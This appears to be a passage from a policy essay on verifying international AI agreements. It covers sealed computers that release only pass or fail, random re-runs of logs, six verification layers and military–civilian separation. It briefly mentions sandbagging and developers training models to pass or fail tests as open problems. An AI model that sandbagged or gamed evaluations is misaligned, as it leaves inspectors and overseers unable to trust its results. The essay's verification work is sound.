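### Machines that release only the answer

Secure computing tries to avoid this exposure by letting a machine examine the secret and report only a conclusion. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest doing this with the confidential computing built into some AI chips. A test might go like this:

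1. When training ends, the developer gives the body a fingerprint of the weights. This is a short number computed from the file, which changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal what is in it.
2. The developer loads the weights into a sealed computer, which checks them against the fingerprint.
3. The inspectors load their test in encrypted form.
4. The model attempts the test inside the sealed computer.
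5. The computer releases one message, "passed" or "did not pass", which both sides read before it leaves the building.

A test with 32 yes-or-no answers can reveal at most 32 bits of information, while a three-terabyte file of weights contains 2.4 × 10¹³ bits. Short secrets are harder to protect. Toner pointed out that a training method may fit into one sentence. English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so a test designed to extract that sentence could in principle do so with a few hundred answers. The developer would therefore want to read the test first, but it could then train the model to pass or fail. Harack and colleagues discuss this under the heading "Who watches the watchers?"

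They also list sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could, as an open problem. A sealed computer cannot detect this by itself. It also doesn't help if the developer fingerprinted a weaker model, so the fingerprint has to come from the chips that did the training.

Even a one-bit answer may reveal a state secret. If a government wants to hide that its model can break into a well-defended network, a machine that reports only "passed" on a test of that ability has disclosed it. Secure computing protects the information behind the answer, but the state must have agreed beforehand to release the answer itself.

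Both sides also have to trust the computers that do the checking. The confidential computing that Scher and Thiergart describe runs on chips from Nvidia, an American company, and like Harack they doubt that it could withstand an attack by a determined state. Harack and colleagues propose using a data centre that both sides have checked, perhaps in a neutral country. Another design, still at an early stage, would mean that neither government has to trust the other's chips. Each side would use its own computers and exchange data only through optical fibres, with a splitter that gives both sides a copy of every message.

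A data centre that both sides trust could also check computing logs. The developer would record every job and deposit fingerprints of the records. Inspectors would then pick short pieces at random and run them again to see whether the results matched. The chance that n checks all miss a false entry is

(1 − f)ⁿ

where f is the share of chip time that the developer has described falsely, assuming that every false piece fails when the inspectors run it again. A hidden run the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take up about 6.5 per cent of the chip time in the imaginary 90-day run, so 45 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. If each piece covered 1,000 chip-hours, a trusted cluster of 500 similar chips could repeat all 45 in about four days. To find false entries amounting to only 0.2 per cent, inspectors would need about 1,500 checks.

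The calculation is encouraging, but it depends on an assumption that is hard to meet. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such a re-run as an unsolved problem. Random checks of declared data centres also cannot find undeclared ones.

### Six layers and how soon they could work

Baker and colleagues combine these ideas into six layers of verification, each of which could eventually provide largely independent evidence.

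| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of what they do, for confidential analysis | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare traffic between chips with the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total chip use, and trusted computers check that declared jobs account for it | Probably needs separate trusted clusters |
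| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between staff | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The last three layers could begin with relatively little preparation, but they are also the ones that state control over a developer weakens most. A Chinese engineer whose family needs permission to travel may say nothing, and an American who told a foreign body about a classified project could go to prison. A treaty could require each country to protect such people in its own law, though an engineer might not trust that protection.

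A power meter does not depend on anyone's courage, but someone could still bypass it. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get round the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They call for trial programmes and for experts to test the designs by attacking them before any state relies on them.

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras. They estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on security device in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. The device could compare a chip's memory with the declared job, and an enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Most of their other methods need years of research.

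Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that states could not yet verify rules for computing in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. Scher and Thiergart point out that closer physical access can often replace the technology until it is ready. A government that wants an agreement next year would therefore have to tolerate much more exposure than one that can wait until the 2030s.

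### Separating military from civilian work

Other measures would reduce the number of secrets an inspector might come across. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A developer could likewise run its classified jobs in a separate data centre, with separate staff and logs. Inspectors would then find no blacked-out hours in the commercial records.

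It might also split the model. On an agreed date it would copy the weights to the military data centre, and from then on different engineers would work on the two versions. This would be expensive, and the two versions would still share some weaknesses. The armed forces would also lose some of the benefit of the company's best engineers.

Separation also creates an obvious hiding place. Scher and Thiergart describe a restriction that could help without revealing any code. Inspectors would check that chips sit in small groups, for example of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could then run a trained model but could not efficiently work together on a large training run. An intelligence agency could use its model in secret while inspectors looked only at the cables. The restriction will weaken if developers learn to train models well over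 slow connections, which Harack and colleagues assume they will.

States might also agree in advance on facts they may not later withhold from inspectors, such as the number of chips at a declared site, the dates when a run started and stopped, and whether a model passed an agreed test. This would go further than freezing a file's status on the day an inspection is announced, because the protection would begin before the file existed. Governments do sometimes limit their own power to keep secrets. The American classification order, for example, already forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law. A developer might deposit a fingerprint of its logs every day. If the government later classified the logs, the inspection body would still know that they existed and could detect any change if it ever saw them.

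Reciprocal disclosure gives each government more in return for the risk (a higher B in the earlier formula), but it does not make a leak less likely (q is unchanged). The United States might let the body run a threshold test on an unreleased Claude model on the same day that China opens the training logs for an unreleased DeepSeek model. The two sides could begin with chip counts, so that neither has to risk its most valuable secret first.

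Governments might also give inspectors security clearances. The United States can share classified information with trusted foreigners, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff with clearances were able to assess the secret SILEX process. A cleared inspector could read the files and report only the conclusion, and could face prison for revealing anything else. But Washington would be very unlikely to clear a Chinese citizen, and Beijing would suspect anyone Washington had cleared. Both might accept inspectors from a third country, but each government would investigate them thoroughly and might try to recruit them as spies.

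### Which design suits which data

No single design covers everything a developer knows.

| Developer data | Most suitable design | What would leave the site | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Sealed computer, or a national institute until one is ready | Pass or fail | The developer supplies a weaker model |
| Algorithmic methods | Secure re-runs; Whole-Lab Inspection if the treaty restricts research itself | Confirmation that the research is permitted | Inspectors remember the method |
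| Training records | Re-running random pieces in a trusted data centre | Confirmation that the records match the model | The developer designs false records to pass |
| Computing logs | Network taps, sensors and daily fingerprints | Total chip time and any unexplained gap | The gap is a classified job |
| Test results | A new test on the premises | Pass or fail | The answer is itself a state secret |

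The weights are easier to protect than their value suggests, because inspectors need to use them but never need to read or keep them. Methods are the hardest to protect, because an inspector who has to judge whether an experiment is permitted must understand it, and will remember it afterwards.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might eventually do this reading. It could study the logs and code inside a sealed computer, report whether it had found a violation, and then be erased. This would answer the broad question about undeclared training and expose much less than Whole-Lab Inspection. But it depends on favourable progress in AI, and each government would worry that the other had secretly trained the system to overlook something.

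### A finding that a rival cannot check

All these protections make the finding harder to believe. If the body reports that a Chinese model did not pass, American officials may ask to see the evidence, but most of these designs would prevent them from seeing it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) similarly warns that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on the opaque judgement of private evaluators, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can check a company's claim only if the claim is clear.

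Cotra's argument is strongest against vague findings, such as that a model is "safe". It is weaker against a finding that a model completed 32 specified steps, because both sides can agree on the steps before anyone sees the model. They could also publish the testing infrastructure and keep only the test content secret, as Harack and colleagues recommend.

Repeating a test would also make its result more credible. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. If the developer keeps a sealed copy of the weights, a second team could repeat the test without relying on the first team's word. American officials who might doubt one team of inspectors would find it harder to dismiss the same result from three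 teams, including one they had chosen.

Several kinds of evidence can also support each other. If each of Baker and colleagues' six layers had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and the layers were fully independent, the chance of all six missing it would be less than 5 per cent. In practice, a government that controls the data centre, the staff and the electricity supply could interfere with several layers at once, so the real chance of missing a violation would be higher.

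At Votkinsk, American inspectors read the X-ray image themselves, so the United States did not have to rely on anyone else's account. An AI agreement could likewise let each government send its own people to build the test, watch the sealed computer and read the one message that comes out. They could tell their leaders that the test was fair without learning how the model worked. Allies and the public would still have to trust the inspectors' account.
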